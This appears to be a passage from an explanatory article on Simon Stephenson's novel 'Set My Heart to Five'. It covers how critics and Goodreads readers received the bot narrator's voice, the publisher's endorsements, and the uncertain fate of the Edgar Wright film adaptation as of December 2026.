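AI has also entered screenwriting, where it threatens Stephenson's income more directly. Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*, discusses Screenburn, an AI screenwriting tool that more than 600 writers and five studios tried before its wider launch in December 2026. Myers is unimpressed and points out that the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, has 21,000 members. The studios make microdramas, which he describes as formulaic stories with a cliffhanger every two minutes. That description may be fair, but the megaplexes in the novel's 2054 also show formulaic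 stories, and people buy thousands of tickets to them.

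## How was the book received, and what became of the film?

Most critics liked *Set My Heart to Five*, and their complaints were usually about Jared's voice. Reviewers in the American trade press, which helps bookshops and libraries decide what to order, had no complaints. Publishers Weekly's reviewer called the story "entertaining and surprisingly poignant", though the review mistakenly describes Stephenson's memoir about his brother as a novel. Library Journal's reviewer recommended the book to fans of Isaac Asimov and of Philip K. Dick, who wrote the novel behind *Blade Runner*, and thought its many allusions to films would make it accessible to people who prefer romances. Dinh-McCrillis attributed the comedy to Jared's objective view of people, though Jared is much less objective about himself.

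Book Marks quotes another critic who was probably writing for librarians, since the extract predicts that "patrons" will flock to the book. The critic suggests it for readers of Graeme Simsion and Gail Honeyman. Simsion's *The Rosie Project* and Honeyman's *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine* have human narrators who are about as literal-minded and socially awkward as Jared. The comparison suggests that Jared's voice owes as much to comic novels about lonely people as to science fiction.

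### Vonnegut and Candide

The Washington Post's reviewer was the most enthusiastic about the novel's voice, suggesting in an extract on Book Marks that Kurt Vonnegut may have found his "first true protege" in Stephenson. Stephenson says on Goodreads that he has been telling people about that line ever since.

The reviewer was thinking particularly of Vonnegut's *Breakfast of Champions* (1973), which also has catchphrases and drawings. In both novels, despair about human beings passes for flippancy, or possibly flippancy passes for despair. In *Breakfast of Champions*, a car dealer reads a science-fiction novel, becomes convinced that everybody except him is an unfeeling machine, and starts attacking people. Jared makes the much less dangerous mistake of believing that he himself is the unfeeling machine.

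The same reviewer calls Jared "Candide in bot clothing", after the hero of Voltaire's 1759 satire. The two are probably alike more in temperament than in their beliefs, since both keep expecting the best of people who have given them little reason to. Candide also believes his tutor's claim that he lives in the best of all possible worlds, even through a war, a shipwreck and an earthquake. Jared similarly believes his makers' claim that bots can't feel, even through the whole of the film *Love Story*, but he gives up this belief fairly early, much sooner than Candide gives up his.

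### The quarrel over the voice

The Washington Post's reviewer found the verbal tics "effective, clever and not overdone", but conceded that the style was somewhat precious and that other readers might not share that enthusiasm. Phelan liked Jared's "sad yet chipper" tone and thought only the truly heartless could deny the art in the book, but he disliked the constant exclamation marks and warned that Jared might be too cute for some. A third critic on Book Marks found the voice "often grating" and the bot jokes terrible, but thought the plot gripping and was pleased that it was more hopeful than *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong.

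Ordinary readers are divided in much the same way. About 2,500 people have rated the novel on Goodreads, giving it an average of roughly 3.9 stars. Two-thirds gave it four or five stars, and about a tenth gave it one or two. A reader called Heidi laughed, cried and planned to read it with her class of ten- and eleven-year-olds. Deb Nance loved it too, but warned that some people would find Jared annoying.

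Several readers complained that there was too much of Jared. Rachel Hall smiled at the first few literal definitions but was exasperated before the halfway point of the nearly 450-page book. A German reader, Andy, felt the joke had worn out and began skimming in the second third. CJ thought computer log files would have been more fun, but found that the book improved about three-quarters of the way through. The Washington Post's reviewer thought the long stretch in Los Angeles was the best part of the novel, so readers who give up in Michigan may miss what the critics most enjoyed.

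Jared is meant to exclaim things like "Humans! I cannot!", but that doesn't make the four-hundredth page any easier to read, because an accurate portrait of a bore can still be boring. His makers gave him these exclamations to make him sound human, and as Carolyn Walsh observes, they make him annoying instead. That is a good joke about designers, and a reader who winces at the exclamations has understood the book.

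A Goodreads reader called Ed, who wrote the most hostile of these reviews, saw this clearly. He accepted that Stephenson had succeeded in writing from the perspective of somebody who doesn't understand emotions, but asked whether that sounded engaging. He overlooked the reader, who does understand them. A more perceptive narrator would have realised at *Love Story* that he was sad, and the episode with the solvent would not have happened.

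A stronger objection from Hall is that Jared's feelings become more complex as the story goes on, but his prose does not. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, the narrator's spelling and sentences improve as an operation makes him more intelligent. Stephenson could have used fewer exclamation marks as Jared grew up. Jared tells the story in the past tense, so he may have composed all of it after his awakening, which would explain why he sounds the same throughout, but then the early chapters ought to sound more grown-up too.

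So the tics probably deserve both the praise and the complaints. They are charming because they let the reader see more than Jared does, but Stephenson uses them so often that a sizeable minority of readers tire of them. Jeanette, who compared the repeated jokes to a laugh track, still gave four stars to his later book, presumably *Sometimes People Die* (2022), a thriller set in an east London hospital.

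### Endorsements

The publisher's description on Apple Books quotes the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow, who calls the book "science fiction satire in the Vonnegut mold". A bookshop page on Reado includes praise from the novelist Mike Chen, who considers it one of the most unique books ever written, and the actor Simon Pegg, who found it "beautiful, funny, heartfelt".

These endorsements may well be sincere, but the publisher chose which ones to print, so they can't show how the book was received in general. Pegg was also not a neutral party, since he had starred in several films by Edgar Wright, the director the publisher was advertising in the same description.

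### The film deal

Producers secured the film rights before the book was published. Shelf Awareness' *Movies* (2020) reported on 1 April that Working Title Films and Complete Fiction had pre-empted the rights, meaning that they made an offer good enough for the seller not to wait for other bids. Working Title is a British production company that had worked with Wright since *Shaun of the Dead*, and Complete Fiction is the company he formed with three long-standing collaborators. According to The Bookseller, they secured the rights alongside Focus Features and Universal Pictures International. Wright would direct, and Stephenson would adapt his own manuscript.

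Stephenson told SYFY WIRE that he got the book to Wright through Wright's producers, with whom he had worked before. In his review, Phelan wondered whether Stephenson had written such an obviously adaptable novel to get round the frustrations of pitching scripts, "in which case, job done". Stephenson told Suffolk Libraries that he had deliberately structured the book a bit like a film because he wanted readers to have the laughter, tears and emotional release that he gets from *Forrest Gump*. He may have had both motives, but because he already knew Wright's producers, he had less need than most screenwriters of a novel to get their attention.

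The critic who found the voice grating thought the story might be "better suited to the screen". A film could keep the chase and the romance and drop most of the exclamation marks. But the comedy would be harder to convey, because Jared looks human and people often cry at *Love Story*. The audience would need to learn that he blames the cleaners for his tears. Voice-over would be the simplest solution, though it would bring back the voice the critic disliked. *Blade Runner* came out in 1982 with narration by its hero, which Ridley Scott removed from later versions.

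Stephenson was more cautious about the film than the novel's description on Apple Books, which announced that the book was "soon to be a major motion picture". In the summer of 2020 he told Suffolk Libraries that he was writing the screenplay for a "potential" film. He said he had been in the business long enough never to get excited until the cameras were rolling, and even then to keep the champagne on ice. He told SYFY WIRE much the same at the end of August, adding that directors like Wright always have several possibilities. By his own account on Goodreads, he has a bottom drawer full of unproduced scripts.

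### What Wright did next

A director who is "attached" to a film has agreed to make it if it goes ahead, but nobody is committed to a date. Empire reported that when Wright took on *Set My Heart to Five*, he was already working remotely on the post-production of *Last Night in Soho*, a psychological horror film. Empire hoped to see both that film and the novel that September, but the pandemic pushed the film back to October 2021. The Playlist's *Edgar Wright To Direct The Upcoming Sci-Fi Film* pointed out that he was also attached to a sequel to *Baby Driver*, his 2017 film about a getaway driver, and that it was unclear which project would come next.

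In February 2021, Wright signed on to a new version of Stephen King's *The Running Man*, about a man who has to survive a lethal television show. It opened in November 2025, although he had taken it on almost a year after Stephenson's film. Ruimy (2026), in *Sydney Sweeney's 'Barbarella' is "Still Moving Forward" at Sony*, reports that it cost $110 million to make and took only $69 million worldwide. That might make a studio more nervous about giving Wright another expensive film set in the future. But Paramount bore the loss, and Stephenson's story would probably need a smaller budget, since it takes place mostly in cinemas, a restaurant and some empty swimming pools.

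A long silence about *Set My Heart to Five* is weak evidence that anyone has given up on the film, since even Wright's sequel to the hit *Baby Driver* has waited more than five years. *Edgar Wright Screens 'The Running Man' for A-List Directors* (Ruimy, 2025) reports that *Baby Driver* took $227 million on a budget of $34 million, and quotes Wright confirming that a script for the sequel exists. He explained that most filmmaking depends on things beyond the director's control, such as "timing, financing, who's available".

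Projects with a director attached can also end up with other people. Wright agreed to direct *The Chain*, a kidnapping thriller, in June 2020 and planned to film it in 2023, but the actors' strike that year disrupted the schedule. In January 2026, HBO ordered it as a television series with Damon Lindelof in charge instead of Wright.

Two other films now compete for Wright's time. One is a remake of *Barbarella*, the 1968 space adventure, starring Sydney Sweeney. In July, Production List (2026), a directory of films in preparation, listed its location as London and its shoot date as still to be announced. Ten days later, Lopez (2026) reported in *Sydney Sweeney's Barbarella movie gets major update* that the film was still in the early stages of development.

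The other is a new film with Simon Pegg. Cavanaugh (2026), in *Simon Pegg Officially Confirms Long-Awaited New Installment in Cult-Classic Series*, quotes Pegg as saying at a recent event that the film was in the "very, very early stages" and that he and Wright had a video call about it the next day. The A.V. Club's *Simon Pegg and Edgar Wright are scooping up a fourth Cornetto flavor* (2026) presents it as an addition to the loose comedy trilogy that began with *Shaun of the Dead*, but Pegg doesn't say this in the quoted remarks. He also doesn't connect the film with Stephenson's novel in them, though he endorsed the book and Phelan found it easy to picture him as Jared.

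As of early December 2026, neither Wright nor the companies appear to have announced that they have started filming *Set My Heart to Five* or cancelled it. It is also unclear who could make the film now. A critic on Book Marks described the novel as "already optioned", but the Bookseller doesn't specify whether the companies bought the film rights outright or took an option, which is an exclusive right to buy them that expires unless producers renew or use it within a set period. If the companies took an option and have let it lapse, Stephenson is free to offer the book to somebody else.
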